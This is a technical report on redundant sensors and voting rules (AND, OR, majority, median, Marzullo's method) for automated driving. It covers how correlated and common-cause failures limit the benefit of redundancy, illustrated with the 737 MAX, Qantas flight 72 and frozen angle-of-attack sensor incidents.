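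Gottschalk and colleagues made a similar calculation for camera images. In their most favourable case, showing directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent subsystems, either of which can detect a road user alone, the requirement falls to 52.2 million frames, which would cost about €40 million at the same price per frame. With three, it falls to 1.54 million.

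In BMW's pedestrian example, Werling and colleagues used the same reasoning on a smaller scale and calculated a miss rate of about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. All three calculations multiply measured error rates to estimate one that engineers cannot measure, which is valid only if the errors are independent or nearly independent.

### How little correlation is too much

For two subsystems with the same error rate, *c* is about 1 + ρ/*p*, so it stays close to 1 only if ρ is well below *p*, which here means below about one in 100,000. If ρ is 0.01, *c* is nearly 800, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to the human fatality rate that the design was supposed to improve on a thousandfold.

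In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues studied three identical sensors under majority voting. Each sensor measures 20 times per second and makes one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours. If the sensors' errors are independent, the vote is wrong 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 10⁻⁵, the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, seven million times higher.

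The factor of seven million is correct but makes the problem look worse than it is. The independent system would make one error in about 270 trillion years, a rate so low that almost any dependence between sensors would raise it by a large factor. With ρ = 10⁻⁵, the three sensors together are still about 30,000 times more reliable than one sensor. The effect of correlation on the amount of testing required is a better measure of the problem. Berk and colleagues calculated how long each sensor would have to be driven without an error to show, with 95% probability, that the voting system errs less than once in 10 million hours. The figures below for ρ = 0.01 and 0.1 follow from their formulas.

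| Error correlation | Error-free test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 hours |
| 0.1 | about 5 million hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The test is still practical for a manufacturer with a few dozen cars at a correlation of 0.0001, but at 0.1, three sensors reduce the required driving by only about three-quarters compared with a single sensor.

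Gottschalk and colleagues found a similar effect. With a correlation of 0.01, their number of frames for two subsystems rises from 52.2 million to 36.9 billion, and they remark that correlations this low are rare in nature. BMW's example is less sensitive to correlation because its target is less strict. If every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.01, the vote misses between 1 pedestrian in 29,000 and 1 in 15,000, three to six times as many as it would if the sensors' errors were independent.

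### Situations that are hard for every channel

Engineers first met this problem in software. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

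The individual versions were good, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 of the cases at least two versions failed together, and in two cases eight did. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, with more than 99% confidence. The students had worked separately, which ruled out copying, but some inputs were harder than others and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

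Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) had already given the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. If two versions fail independently on each particular input, both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

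(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance in difficulty across inputs is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, software versions written by teams that never communicated will fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates.

A situation can be harder for a camera than for a radar, so each sensor needs its own θ. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller made this extension in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). The variance then becomes a covariance, which is positive if the two channels tend to fail in the same situations and negative if one tends to be reliable where the other tends to fail. This is the theoretical case for combining different types of sensor instead of duplicating one.

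Suppose a tenth of all dangers occur in heavy rain, and the sensors miss independently within each kind of weather. The rates are invented, but they average to the 2% and 5% used so far.

| Weather | Share of dangers | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 11% | 23% | 2.53% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.28% |

The share of dangers that both sensors miss is 0.28%, nearly three times the 0.1% expected if they missed dangers independently at their average rates. The correlation between their misses is about 0.06. Neither sensor affects the other. Heavy rain alone produces the correlation, and about nine in ten joint misses happen in it. If the car did not drive in heavy rain, its joint miss rate would be 0.03%.

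Rain is only one of many faults that could make sensors err together. The fault catalogue by Possenti and colleagues lists rain, snow and ice, airborne dust, dirt on the sensors' windows, water inside the housings, misalignment and timing errors as faults that can affect cameras, lidars and radars alike. Fog affects only the camera and the lidar, so a camera and a radar joined by an OR rule should cope with fog better than a camera and a lidar would.

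The catalogue lists which sensors a cause can affect, but not how often they fail together. Rain can blind a camera while barely weakening a radar. When a lorry splashes mud on two sensors, it may cover one sensor's window and leave the other's clean. To estimate the correlation between failures, engineers need to record all the sensors at the same moments and count the dangers that more than one missed.

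Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that the errors of different sensors are nearly independent. They write that bad weather impairs a camera but not a radar, and that irrelevant metal objects can mislead a radar but are unlikely to mislead a camera. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but they expect different kinds of error, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting false ones because of reflections from particles in the air.

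The case for independence is fairly convincing for the camera and the radar, although rain and dirt can still weaken a radar's signal. It is weaker for the camera and the lidar. According to Possenti and colleagues, fog, rain and snow also reduce a lidar's range and make its point cloud sparser, which would make it miss objects too. The bound of 6*cp*² requires every pair of subsystems to be nearly independent, so it no longer holds if even one pair is not.

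Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect a car in heavy fog to slow down, because the affected sensors would report that driving fast is dangerous. At the lower speed, an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. Under their majority vote, however, if only the lidar reported the danger, the other two subsystems would outvote it.

### What separately trained networks had in common

Neural networks can add to the correlation between sensor errors if the same images are hard for them to classify. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten letters and one of photographs of animals and vehicles, and counted how often both networks misclassified the same image.

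When the two networks learned from the same training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on entirely separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66. Even then, for the letters, when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60% of the time, although each was wrong on only about 10% of images overall.

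In one experiment, two networks were trained with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation between their mistakes on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. Networks can apparently learn to make different mistakes, but past a certain point the correlation falls because they make more mistakes overall.

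Varying the networks' input lowered the correlation more than varying their training. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Individual networks were right on 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. Of the experiments, this one is the most similar to using several sensors, and it supports the idea that different views of a scene produce different errors. However, a correlation of 0.25 is still far too high for the validation argument.

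These networks had only two or three convolutional layers, which was small even in 2021. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars, so 0.57 and 0.25 are not suitable values for calculations about a modern car. The experiments still show that separate training data and designs are not enough to make errors independent.

### Proving that the correlation is low

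Engineers could in principle measure the correlation between their own sensors and show that it is low enough. Berk and colleagues expected that this would probably take more testing than the sensors themselves. Gottschalk and colleagues sketched a proof of how much, for two subsystems:

1. Let *p* be the error rate that the whole system has to meet. If the subsystems are independent, each needs an error rate of only √*p*.
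2. The saving survives only if the correlation is no larger than about √*p* either.
3. The uncertainty in a correlation estimated from *N* samples is about 1/√*N*.
4. To show that the correlation is below √*p*, the engineers need 1/√*N* to be smaller than √*p*, so *N* has to be larger than 1/*p*.

The exact requirement is between about 3/*p* and 14/*p*, depending on the confidence level. The engineers therefore save no testing compared with testing the whole system directly, which takes between about 3/*p* and 9/*p*.

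The uncertainty formula in the third step comes from statistics for bell-shaped data and is only a rough guide for rare yes-or-no errors, but the same conclusion follows from a simpler argument. If a system fails only when both subsystems err, its failures are the joint errors. Showing that joint errors are rare enough is therefore the same task as showing that the system fails rarely enough, and knowing how good each subsystem is doesn't shorten it.

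A test as small as the 1,000 pedestrian encounters in BMW's example reveals little about the correlation between sensor errors. One sensor missed one pedestrian and another missed two. If they missed three different pedestrians, the measured correlation is practically zero and the sensors look independent. If both missed one of the same pedestrians, the measured correlation is 0.71 and they look nearly useless as a pair.

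Joint errors are hard to find in data from cars on the road. If only one of two sensors detects a pedestrian, the recorded data shows the disagreement and an engineer can investigate, but if both miss the pedestrian, the data shows no disagreement. Finding joint errors requires an independent record of what was on the road, such as human labels or the known positions of obstacles that engineers placed on a test track.

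### Modelling the causes

The proof sketch applies to engineers who know nothing about their sensors except the test results. Werling and colleagues use knowledge about what makes the sensors fail, in a step they call dependent performance analysis. One of them, Daniel Straub, also co-wrote Berk and colleagues' warning against assuming independence.

The first step is to find the conditions that affect each channel, such as rain, the car's speed or the angle of an obstacle. Test drivers vary these conditions systematically on a closed track. A condition with only a weak effect on individual channels still goes into the model if it affects several of them, because it might influence the overall risk.

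The conditions may matter only in combination. In an illustration with simulated data, 100 runs that varied one factor at a time showed no effect from the angle of another vehicle, because the angle mattered only at higher speeds and every run that changed it was slow. A set of 96 runs covering all 16 combinations of four factors showed the effect. A test programme that varies one factor at a time could likewise miss a shared cause of sensor errors.

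Next, the engineers draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each arrow has probabilities attached. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. A model that treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate collisions, because the car detects obstacles late in the same weather in which it needs the most room to stop. The engineers estimate how conditions vary together from the company's fleet data where the fleet has recorded them together, and otherwise rely on known causes. A computer then draws many random situations from the network and calculates how often people would get hurt.

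If a shared cause has a few distinct states, such as rain and no rain, Werling and colleagues split the test data by state and estimate each channel's failure rate separately in each one. In the weather example above, this would give the correct joint miss rate of 0.28% without the engineers having to observe any joint misses. They would need only enough misses by each sensor in each kind of weather, which are far more common. This answers the proof sketch by replacing an infeasible measurement with several feasible ones.

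Accounting for shared causes works only if the engineers have found all the important ones and the sensors err independently once those are accounted for. Gottschalk and colleagues tried something similar with their image networks by sorting the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the networks were about them. The correlation between the networks' errors was lowest in the most uncertain group, but even there it was about 0.25 for networks trained on separate data, and statistical tests still rejected independence. In the groups where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. Some of the shared errors may come from mislabeled images, which count as a mistake for every network, but sorting by uncertainty did not remove the dependence.

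Werling and colleagues justify treating complete channel failures as independent by pointing to the design, which uses different types of sensor and networks trained on separate data. In the image experiments, separate data lowered the correlation for letters only from 0.71 to 0.58, so independence has to come mostly from the differences between the sensors. Werling and colleagues also mention existing models of dependent failures, such as the beta factor model, which attributes a fixed share of failures to common causes, but they acknowledge that estimating the parameters from rare failures is difficult.

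An engineer who can't measure the correlation between sensors can still calculate how much a design would tolerate. With the miss rates in BMW's example, a two-out-of-three vote is certain to miss fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 only if the correlation between each pair of sensors stays below about 0.016. At 0.25, the value for the networks that saw digits from different angles, the vote would miss between 7 and 14 pedestrians in 10,000, compared with about 10 for the best of the three sensors on its own.

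## Broken and silent sensors

This report has so far assumed that every sensor works, even if it is sometimes wrong. A broken sensor can give the same wrong answer on every road until someone repairs it. A radar with a dead transmitter receives no echoes, so its channel is stuck at "clear". A short circuit could leave a channel stuck at "danger".

| Rule | One channel stuck at "clear" | One channel stuck at "danger" |
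|---|---|---|
| AND, two channels | never acts | the other channel decides alone |
| OR, two channels | the other channel decides alone | always acts |
| Two out of three | AND on the other two | OR on the other two |

The majority vote keeps working after either fault, but its error rates change a lot. If the lidar in the running example is stuck at "clear", the camera and the radar must both report a danger before the car brakes, so the miss rate rises from 0.3% to 6.9%. If it is stuck at "danger", a report from either the camera or the radar is enough to make the car brake, so the false-alarm rate rises from 0.02% to 1.5%.

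Lundteigen and Rausand show that a *k*-out-of-*n* vote can still work with up to *n* − *k* channels stuck at "clear" and up to *k* − 1 stuck at "danger". With four channels, for example, a 2-out-of-4 vote tolerates two channels stuck at "clear" and one stuck at "danger", while a 3-out-of-4 vote tolerates one stuck at "clear" and two stuck at "danger". As with errors of judgement, adding protection against one kind of fault without losing protection against the other requires an extra channel.

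### What a missing vote counts as

A silent channel sends no vote, perhaps because a cable has come loose or a processor has crashed, so the software has to substitute one. If it counts silence as "clear", a two-out-of-three vote becomes AND on the remaining two channels, and if it counts silence as "danger", the vote becomes OR, though the design documents would still describe the system as two-out-of-three.

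The consequences are more drastic with two channels. An AND pair that counts silence as "clear" can't act until someone repairs the silent channel, while an OR pair that counts silence as "danger" acts whenever either channel goes silent, for example because of a loose cable.

A programmer can accidentally make the software count a sensor's silence as "clear". For example, a working radar might send an empty list of objects when the road is empty, and the software might treat a missing message as an empty list. To avoid this, the channel can send a regular signal that it is working, even when it detects no objects.

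Another option is to stop using the silent channel. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) analyses a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. One drives while the other stands by, so there is no vote. If a control unit reports a fault or stops sending signals, the rest of the system has 200 milliseconds to switch to a working fallback. A car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 metres in that time. The car then slows down and asks the driver to take over.

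This arrangement needs fewer components than voting, but it relies on the faulty channel reporting its fault or going silent. According to Schmid and colleagues, the car loses the driving function if a fault in normal operation goes undetected, or if a second fault occurs after the switch.

### Faults that stay hidden until the next test

A channel stuck at "clear" may seem to work for months, because "clear" is nearly always the correct reading. Engineers in process plants therefore calculate the **average probability of failure on demand**, the chance that the protection will not work when a real danger arises.

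Suppose hidden faults of this kind occur in each channel at a rate of *λ* per hour, and technicians test all the channels every *T* hours and repair what they find. As long as the numbers are small, the chance that one channel has failed *t* hours after a test is about *λt*. It rises steadily from 0 to *λT*, so its average is *λT*/2. The other formulas follow in the same way:

- An OR pair fails only if both channels have failed, which has probability (*λt*)². The average over the interval is (*λT*)²/3.
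- An AND pair fails if either channel has failed, which has probability of about 2*λt*. The average is *λT*.
- A two-out-of-three vote fails if any of the three possible pairs has failed, which has probability of about 3(*λt*)². The average is (*λT*)².

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive these formulas for identical channels that fail independently and are as good as new after each test. The average for the OR pair is a third larger than (*λT*)²/4, the square of the single channel's average, because both channels are more likely to have failed late in the test interval, just as both the camera and the radar were more likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain.

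With one fault per million hours (*λ* = 10⁻⁶) and a yearly test (*T* = 8,760 hours), a single channel is out of order for an average of 38 hours a year. An AND pair is out of order for 77 hours, a two-out-of-three vote for 40 minutes and an OR pair for 13 minutes.

These last two figures are too low, because some faults have a common cause. The **beta factor**, *β*, is the share of a channel's failures that disable all the channels at once. These failures add *βλT*/2 to the probability for both the OR pair and the majority vote. With *β* = 5%, the added probability is 0.05 × 0.00438, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

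| Rule | Formula without common causes | Independent faults only | With *β* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *λT*/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| OR (1-out-of-2) | (*λT*)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AND (2-out-of-2) | *λT* | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Two out of three | (*λT*)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Common causes now account for about 90% of the OR pair's failures and 76% of the majority vote's. Including them reduces the OR pair's improvement over a single channel from 171 times to 18 times. Adding more channels cannot raise the improvement above 1/*β*, which is twentyfold here. The beta factor limits the benefit of redundancy against faults, just as the correlation *ρ* limits it against errors of judgement.

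Common causes of failure also make the choice between OR and majority voting less important for safety. The majority vote fails three times as often as the OR pair when there are no common causes, but only about 19% more often when there are.

All this depends on *β*, which is hard to establish. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors for different kinds of equipment from operational experience. The fuller formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) use separate beta factors for hidden faults and for those that diagnostics detect, and also include repair time.

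The plant formulas cover only broken equipment. The camera in the running example misses 2% of dangers even when it has no fault, and a hidden fault at the rate used here would add only about 0.4 percentage points. A car maker who used only these formulas would overlook most of the camera's misses.

### How often faults stop the machine for nothing

A similar calculation gives the rate of spurious trips. Let *λ* now be the rate at which faults leave a channel stuck at "danger", and let *R* be the average repair time. An OR pair trips whenever either channel fails, so its rate is 2*λ*. An AND pair trips only if the second channel fails while the first is awaiting repair. First failures occur at a rate of 2*λ*, and the chance of a second within the repair time is *λR*, so the pair's rate is 2*λ*²*R*. For three channels under majority voting, the rate is 3*λ* × 2*λR* = 6*λ*²*R*.

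*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives these formulas, along with a common-cause term, *βλ*, for AND and majority voting. The table assumes the same fault rate as before, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a one-day repair.

| Rule | Rate without common causes | Average time between trips, independent faults | With *β* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *λ* | 114 years | 114 years |
| OR | 2*λ* | 57 years | 59 years |
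| AND | 2*λ*²*R* | 2.4 million years | 2,300 years |
| Two out of three | 6*λ*²*R* | 790,000 years | 2,300 years |

When common-cause failures are included, a majority vote trips no more often than AND and about 39 times less often than OR. It also has a low probability of failure on demand. Together, these results strongly support adding a third channel, at least as protection against faults.

Common-cause faults make the OR pair's spurious trips slightly rarer, because a fault shared by both sensors stops the machine once instead of twice. Ye's formula omits this effect. Lundteigen and Rausand find the same effect for three channels and call it "slightly odd", but it is correct, and it matches the small drop in the OR rule's false alarms when sensor errors are correlated. They also warn against using the same beta factor for faults that cause spurious trips and faults that prevent necessary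 ones. A jammed actuator, for example, can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

The very low spurious-trip rates for AND and majority voting depend on someone noticing the first broken channel. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* states that such formulas assume every fault of this kind is detected, for instance by an alarm when channels disagree. Without an alarm, a channel stuck at "danger" in an AND pair would stay there until the yearly test, and the other channel alone would determine whether the system trips. Independent faults would then cause about 180 times as many spurious trips.

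### Self-diagnosis and running with one channel fewer

Many channels test themselves while they run. Suppose these self-tests immediately catch 90% of the faults that leave a channel stuck at "clear", and a repair takes a day. A single channel's probability of failure on demand then falls from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. This is within a factor of two of the probability for an OR pair without self-tests, so good self-tests can reduce the probability of failure nearly as much as adding a second sensor.

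Comparing channels also helps detect faults. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the channel that disagrees with the other two is probably the faulty one. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for fusing sensor data can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it, so nobody knows it needs repair.

Once diagnostics have found a fault, the operator has to decide what to do until the repair is finished. Lundteigen and Rausand consider an OR pair with a month-long repair. If technicians disconnect both channels for the whole month, repairs add 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of failure on demand, 57 times as much as the hidden faults do. If they leave the healthy channel on, repairs add 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ according to the paper's table, but that calculation omits the probability that a repair is needed. Including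 it lowers the figure to about 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the operator stops the machine during the repair, repairs add nothing.

A two-out-of-three system that has lost a channel can combine the remaining two with AND or OR. Based on the averages for *β* = 5%, AND would fail on demand about 30 times as often as the intact system and twice as often as a single channel. OR would do slightly better than the intact system but cause more spurious trips, though the chance of one during a one-day repair is about 1 in 21,000. For a plant that can stop safely, OR is the better choice until the third channel is back.

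A car is different because working sensors also raise false alarms. If the lidar failed and the car switched to camera OR radar, its false-alarm rate would be 75 times higher for the rest of the journey. Switching to camera AND radar would multiply its misses by 23. Both are poor options at motorway speed, which is a reason to slow down and hand over to the driver, as BMW's design does.

### Combining measurements instead of votes

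Some sensors produce a number, and the machine has to choose a value before it decides anything. For example, small vanes on an aircraft's fuselage turn with the airflow to measure the **angle of attack**, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

**Mid-value selection** uses the median of three readings. If two sensors read 2.3° and 2.5° and a broken one reads 50.6°, the average is 18.5° but the median is 2.5°. One broken sensor cannot move the median outside the range of the two good readings. As with confidence scores, comparing the median with a limit is equivalent to a two-out-of-three vote, so two broken sensors can make the result wrong.

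Keith Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, proposed a method that uses each sensor's accuracy to turn its reading into an interval, which must contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The method returns the smallest interval that covers all the points meeting this condition.

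If each of the three sensors above is accurate to within 1° when working, their intervals are 1.3° to 3.3°, 1.5° to 3.5° and 49.6° to 51.6°. If at most one sensor is faulty, the true value lies between 1.5° and 3.3°, where two intervals overlap. The last interval overlaps neither of the others, so its sensor is the broken one. With three sensors and one fault, the resulting range is never wider than the widest of the three intervals. Its lowest and highest points each lie in two of the three intervals, so at least one interval contains both.

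Marzullo's method can also detect when its assumption of at most one faulty sensor is wrong. If the sensors read 2°, 20° and 50°, no two intervals overlap, so more than one sensor must be faulty and the method returns nothing. The median would be 20°, with no sign of a fault. But if two sensors fail at nearly the same value, both methods return roughly that value.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors on its forward fuselage. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes them on an older version of the aircraft. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any given flight.

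On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, again after a sensor failure triggered MCAS. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the left sensor's vane.

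Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up. This amounts to an AND rule, because MCAS can act only when the sensors agree. The rule is suitable because pilots can fly without MCAS, but MCAS can crash the aircraft if it activates wrongly. However, a single broken sensor can disable MCAS. The comparison should detect damage from a bird strike, since a bird is unlikely to damage the sensors on both sides in the same way.

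### Qantas flight 72

An Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, but on 7 October 2008 wrong data from one source made Qantas flight 72 dive. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that one of the three units supplying air data had started sending brief, wildly wrong values. The flight control computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

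The computers used the median for most measurements but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slid sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same direction, and the median would follow them. Airbus therefore used a more elaborate procedure:

1. The computers normally averaged sensors 1 and 2.
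2. If either strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they took a new average of sensors 1 and 2 without first comparing it with sensor 3.

On flight 72, a spike lasting less than a second started the 1.2-second hold, and another was present when the hold ended. The computers averaged a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3°, got about 26°, and moved the elevators to prevent a stall. Airbus had designed the system to guard against a correlated error, but this left it vulnerable to a single fault. A plain median would have ignored the spikes, because the other two units worked normally throughout.

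Self-diagnosis did not help much either. The faulty unit marked its navigation data as invalid but sent the false angles as valid, because none of its self-tests checked for this kind of fault. Each flight control computer does its calculations twice and compares the results. The two calculations sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, so their results differed, and within three minutes all three computers had recorded faults in themselves rather than in the unit.

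The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the limit that certification rules set for an event of this severity. Airbus redesigned the procedure so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011).

Airbus had also known during development that if two sensors gave similar wrong readings at the same time, the computers would reject the correct one. It considered such a failure "extremely improbable", a category for events that happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

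### Two frozen sensors against one

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors on an Airbus A320 froze on the same flight. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and flight 888T from Perpignan was a check flight with seven people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water got into at least two of the three and later froze.

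According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, sensors 1 and 2 remained in the same position from about 32,000 feet until the end of the flight. Albright (2016) notes in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* that they had frozen at 4.2° and 3.8°. These values are plausible for level flight, and the crew noticed nothing.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude to check that its stall protection worked. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had made the protection inoperative. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died. The sensors were only part of the cause, since the pilots also lacked training for such check flights.

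A later incident shows in more detail how two frozen sensors can override a working one. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing away from Bilbao when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the aircraft's computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. If two readings agree, the third is twice as far from the average as they are, so it crosses the limit first. The computers use only sensors 1 and 2 to control the aircraft until they reject one of them.

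About seven minutes after the sensors froze, the stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. A minute into the descent, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that was working. The captain stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet, but had to keep pulling on the sidestick to hold it level.

The diagnostics misled the crew as well. The maintenance display showed a fault message for sensor 3, so the crew switched off its data unit, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then looked at the readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. Switching off unit 2 disabled the protection and restored normal handling 55 minutes after the dive began.

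Similar frozen readings had opposite effects on the two flights. At Perpignan, the real angle of attack rose until the aircraft stalled, but the frozen readings stayed below the level that triggers the protection, so the sensors were in effect stuck at "clear". That level falls as an aircraft flies faster. On the A321 it fell to 4.2°, below the frozen readings, so the sensors were in effect stuck at "danger". A designer therefore can't know in advance which of the two faults the voting rule will have to tolerate when a measurement freezes.

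The median and Marzullo's method would also have accepted the frozen sensors' readings. A check for unusually constant readings would have had several minutes to find the fault on the A321, although it would need to allow for the steady angles of normal cruise. Airbus initially told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the fault recurred. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, then required airlines to replace the sensors.

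## Deciding whether two sensors saw the same object

A car's camera and radar each produce a list of objects, and before any vote the software has to decide which entries on the two lists refer to the same object. If the camera reports a pedestrian 42 metres ahead and the radar reports something 40 metres ahead, they may have detected one person or two. An aircraft's computers can compare the readings from its three angle-of-attack sensors directly, because all three measure the same angle.

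### Matching detections

Late fusion typically goes through five steps:

1. **Align the clocks.** The sensors measure at different moments, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. The software needs to know how old each measurement is.
2. **Align the coordinates.** The software converts all positions into one coordinate system fixed to the car. This requires the exact angle of every sensor, which heat and vibration can change. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, cite studies in which the alignment of cameras and lidar drifted by 0.5° to 2° in use. An error of 2° shifts an object 50 metres away by 1.7 metres.
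3. **Predict positions.** Using each object's estimated speed and direction, the software calculates where all the objects are at one common moment.
4. **Match.** It pairs two detections if they are close enough together or if the boxes drawn around them overlap enough.
5. **Vote.** It applies the AND, OR or majority rule to each object.

The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A minimum overlap of 0.3 is much stricter for small objects. The centres of two boxes 70 centimetres wide around a pedestrian can be at most 38 centimetres apart, while those of two boxes 4.5 metres long around a car can be up to 2.4 metres apart lengthwise.

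Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian who is now 40 metres away, and the software matches two detections if they are no more than 2 metres apart. The radar measures the distance correctly. The camera overestimates distances by 4%, and its image is 50 milliseconds old. The pedestrian was 40.7 metres away when the camera took the image, so the camera reports 42.3 metres. If the software corrects for the car's movement since then, the detections are 1.6 metres apart and match. If a clock fault makes the image seem current, the software doesn't make this correction, and the detections don't match because they are 2.3 metres apart.

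The software now has two objects with one vote each. The AND rule rejects both, so the car doesn't brake, although both sensors detected the pedestrian. The OR rule accepts both and reports two pedestrians, which does little harm here because the car brakes for the nearer one. A sideways error could be worse, since it could put the duplicate in the car's lane while the real pedestrian is on the pavement. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, treat an error of about 1 metre as critical for this reason. They also note that a large position error can count as both a miss and a false alarm.

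If matching fails for 5% of the dangers that both sensors detect, the AND rule's miss rate in the running example rises from 6.9% to 11.6%. The OR rule still misses only 0.1%, but it reports one object as two in 4.7% of cases. A two-out-of-three vote is less affected by matching failures, because the radar and lidar detections can still match when the camera's detection is in the wrong place.

A wider limit prevents these failures but joins separate objects. With a limit of 3 metres, a poster that the camera mistakes for a person could match the radar echo of a metal post 2.5 metres away, and the AND rule would make the car brake. Under the OR rule, if the camera detects only one of two people walking 2.5 metres apart and the radar detects only the other, the software merges them and one person disappears from the list.

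### Where only one sensor reaches

Even perfect matching can't help when only one sensor can detect the object. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a set of recordings of city driving in Boston and Singapore, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results directly give the detection rates for AND and OR.

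| Distance | Camera | Lidar | Both (AND) | Either (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 81.3% | 84.4% | 70.9% | 94.8% |
| 10–30 m | 57.5% | 69.0% | 46.2% | 80.3% |
| 30–50 m | 37.9% | 57.1% | 30.2% | 64.8% |
| Over 50 m | 22.9% | 37.9% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| All | 46.4% | 60.2% | 37.8% | 68.8% |

Beyond 50 metres, the AND rule would report fewer than one object in five. The rates are low partly because they cover single frames and objects all around the car, including partly hidden ones. Some of the misses are probably position errors, because an object counted as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than 0.3. The study did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how many more the OR rule would produce.

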